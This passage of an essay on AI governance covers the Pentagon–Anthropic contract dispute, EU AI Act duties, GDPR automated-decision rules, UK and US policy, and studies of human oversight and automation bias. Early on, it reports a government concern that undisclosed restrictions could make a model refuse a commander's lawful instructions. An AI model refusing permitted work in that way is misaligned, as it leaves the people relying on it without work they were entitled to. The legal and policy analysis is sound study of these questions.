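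Under an "any lawful use" term, the customer chooses the purpose and only the law limits it. According to the legal news site Lawfare, the government justified this term by saying that it distrusted Anthropic and feared that undisclosed restrictions inside the product could endanger soldiers and civilians. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the think tank America First Policy Institute, adds that a military can't plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will refuse an instruction.

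Anthropic's side replied that a customer who dislikes a product can stop buying it. It also argued, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), that Hegseth had to try less drastic measures before applying a label usually reserved for companies from adversary countries. The concern about reliability is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to exclude Claude from other contractors' work.

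The dispute went to two courts because the government had used two different laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority treated weighing the risks of new technology as the secretary's responsibility.

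On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

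While the September ruling stands, a developer that insists on limits risks losing both the department and military contractors as customers. The department can turn to a supplier that accepts "any lawful use", and Anthropic would then lose business without preventing the use. A customer that fears hidden restrictions is also unlikely to let the developer monitor how it uses the model.

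## What the law requires when use changes or human review is removed

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon used its model, but the Pentagon refused the terms. A law can impose duties on developers and deployers whatever their contract says. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, while Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the same model is high-risk or almost unregulated can therefore depend on how it is used.

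### When a new purpose makes the deployer a provider

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. It must manage risks, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 25*, as published by the European Commission, a deployer takes on all these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

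The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments passed in July 2026 specify that it must provide adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and they allow fines for refusing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

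The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to use such exclusions as a formality. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes the banned use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their systems for recruitment or public sector decisions.

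### An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. A recruiter pastes the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, asks it to rank them and reads the top 20.

This use is almost certainly high-risk. The Commission's examples include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The recruiter's involvement does not change this, because the test in the draft guidelines is whether the output materially influences who advances (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change the purpose and area a system is intended for.

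Who has the provider's duties depends on what the chatbot's developer has said about it.

| Developer's position on hiring | Status under the draft guidelines | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the chatbot as suitable for any task | High-risk from the start | Developer |
| Bans hiring in its terms but advertises the chatbot to recruiters | High-risk, because the ban is contradicted | Developer |
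| Rules out hiring clearly in all its material | Not high-risk until someone uses it for hiring | Probably the employer |

In the last row, the employer would have to document and test a model it did not build, and the developer could refuse to help. Few employers could do that, so in practice the law comes close to banning this use. That may be right for a use the developer never tested, but the law only has this effect if recruiters know that a prompt can make their company a provider.

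The word "probably" is needed because the Act does not specify whether typing a prompt modifies an intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's statements, which a customer cannot rewrite. But if only those statements counted, the rule about deployers who change a purpose would rarely apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes general-purpose and agentic systems as particularly hard to classify for this reason. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Angene expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, but these will not bind the courts.

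### What deployers and providers must watch

If the developer is the provider, the employer still has a deployer's duties under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. The employer must follow the instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. It must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These conditions are close to what a real review needs, but the article doesn't mention time, so a recruiter with full authority and 90 seconds per CV could satisfy the wording.

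The employer must also monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop and inform the provider and the authorities. These rules work better for faults in the product than for changes in its use. For example, instructions written for drafting job adverts would not include checks for bias in rankings.

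*Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to include a post-market monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The provider must collect data from deployers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its life, and analyse it to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, so its detailed contents are not settled.

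Performance under the Act relates only to the intended purpose, so a provider could measure it carefully and never notice that a customer was using the system for a different purpose. The template should therefore include a question about what decision the output informs.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's note on draft guidance, explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

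A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so a chatbot that ranked women lower might qualify. But the reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of the incident, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Someone at the employer would have to compare the results for men and women before there was anything to report.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

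Most of these requirements are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 25 and 26 also apply from these dates. Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect before then.

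The EU blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is a poor fit for a law concerned with purpose, because a hospital or insurer can turn a planning tool into a basis for refusals without altering the software. Article 25 might still apply to a deployer that does this after 2027, but the text does not make clear which rule takes precedence.

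The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. People who oversee high-risk systems must still meet a stricter requirement of competence.

### SCHUFA and the right to a human decision

The employer can't wait until December 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and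 contest the decision.

For years an organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result or by leaving the decision to another company. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) dealt with the second arrangement. It was the first interpretation of Article 22 by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A bank had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

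The court held that producing the score was an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision. On that view, OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score, since the bank did not know how it worked. Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* explains that the ruling places the duty on the company that makes the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people whether or not they know about it.

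In February 2025 the court went further in a case about another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Unlike in Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

The SCHUFA judgment sets no minimum percentage of decisions that must follow a score before they count as "drawing strongly" on it. A score that determines the outcome in nearly every case clearly meets the test. If the same test applied in America, Kentucky's bail recommendations would probably not meet it, because most judges departed from them so often. For cases in between, the rate of agreement can mislead. If a score is right 95% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about as often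 as someone who never opens a file. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check what the reviewer did in the 5% of cases where the score was wrong.

In the hiring example, the recruiter reviews the top 20 applicants but nobody opens the other 180 files, so the ranking alone determines the outcome for those applicants. Suppose 30 of the 200 are well qualified and the chatbot puts 15 of them in the top 20. The recruiter can correct the five mistakes on the shortlist but cannot recover the 15 well-qualified applicants left off it. Reading 20 of the unread files at random would give about an 84% chance of finding at least one of them. Reading all 200 files for five minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is feasible for many jobs.

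### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a quick signature should not count as review. The Act also requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This is close to the question in SCHUFA, though the EU judgment does not bind British courts.

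Since 5 February 2026, British law has generally permitted automated decision-making with safeguards, where it previously prohibited it with exceptions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, organisations must let people make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, began consulting on new guidance.

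The British employer may therefore reject the 180 applicants automatically and review a rejection only when someone asks. This takes less work than reading every file, and many employers already do it. But it leaves applicants to find the errors, and many people in the Robodebt pilots never responded.

### M-25-21 and US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025.

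The memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It lists uses that are presumed to qualify, including many in health care, law enforcement, hiring and access to government benefits. An agency can decide in writing that a listed use does not fit the definition. As under the EU's draft guidelines, involving a person in the process does not by itself remove a system from the category.

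For each high-impact use an agency must

- test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact;
- monitor it for poor performance and adverse effects, including changes in the context of use;
- train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

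This monitoring duty is better suited to changed purposes than the EU's because it mentions context. For example, an agency would have a specific change to report if it began treating a list of contracts to review as a list of contracts to cancel.

Agencies had a year to comply, and since 3 April 2026 they have had to stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver or qualifies as a small pilot. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers, reassess them and report them to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

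Waivers make sense where a test would delay an urgent service. But the official who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency and doesn't need outside approval. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An agency also can't classify a system it doesn't know about, such as Justin Fox's spreadsheet of ChatGPT answers.

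The number of uses an agency has classed as high-impact is therefore a poor measure of its compliance since the deadline. A low number could mean that the agency uses little AI, that it has defined the category to exclude its systems, or that employees are using chatbots informally. An inspector could check by sampling recent refusals and dismissals and asking the staff responsible how they made those decisions.

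Some states have gone further in particular fields. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and forbids state-regulated health plans from using AI that relies solely on group data. Medicare has a similar rule for private plans. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI. Compliance with the Illinois law depends on who was hired, which an employer can measure, and the law doesn't require a human reviewer.

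### Whether a reviewer catches errors

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that human involvement protects the people affected. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from several countries and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

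Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human review helps an agency justify a faulty system, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails. The judge in Loomis's case had a warning and full discretion, and the appeal court treated both as reasons to uphold the sentence.

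Later experiments considerably support his first objection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
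|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did much worse after a wrong suggestion. These were specialists taking a quiet test with the image in front of them, and most caseworkers don't have all those advantages. However, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and radiologists might grow suspicious of such a tool within a few weeks.

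*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested hiring decisions by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased version, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. They make such decisions in their jobs, so the result bears directly on the human reviewers that EU law relies on.

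The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is good evidence that people don't give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, since they may defer too much to human experts as well.

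*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Such an average covers accuracy on a set task, so it leaves out what a reviewer may know about a case that the task did not include, such as a claimant's explanation of a gap in their wages.

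### Better reviews, institutional checks and appeals

One reply to Green is that most reviewers work in conditions in which anyone would fail, and that those conditions can change. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An employer that chose its software by asking recruiters which version they preferred would therefore probably pick a less effective one.

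Reviewers also need information that the model has not seen, such as the payment details that Australian officers obtained from employers before Robodebt. Managers can test whether review is working by secretly adding a few files with known errors to the queue. If reviewers approve eight out of ten of these, their approval of other files is very little evidence that those files are correct. The test takes some staff time and may annoy people, but it measures how often reviewers catch errors, which the override rate does not.

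Green wants to move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Approval alone is not enough, since a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on misleading information. The requirements before approval would have been harder to meet, because the department would have needed good results from its pilots. These requirements would cause delays, including for people who would benefit from a good system, and small agencies may be unable to run such trials.

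Appeals don't depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, and they involve the person who knows most about the case. They worked for many individuals in Australia and Michigan, but the automated rules kept producing errors for everyone else. An agency has to treat a successful appeal as information about the rule as well as about one claimant. A law could require the agency to stop and re-examine similar cases once appeals against an automated rule succeed above a set rate. Under such a law, Michigan's appeal results would have required the agency to check the cases nobody had appealed.
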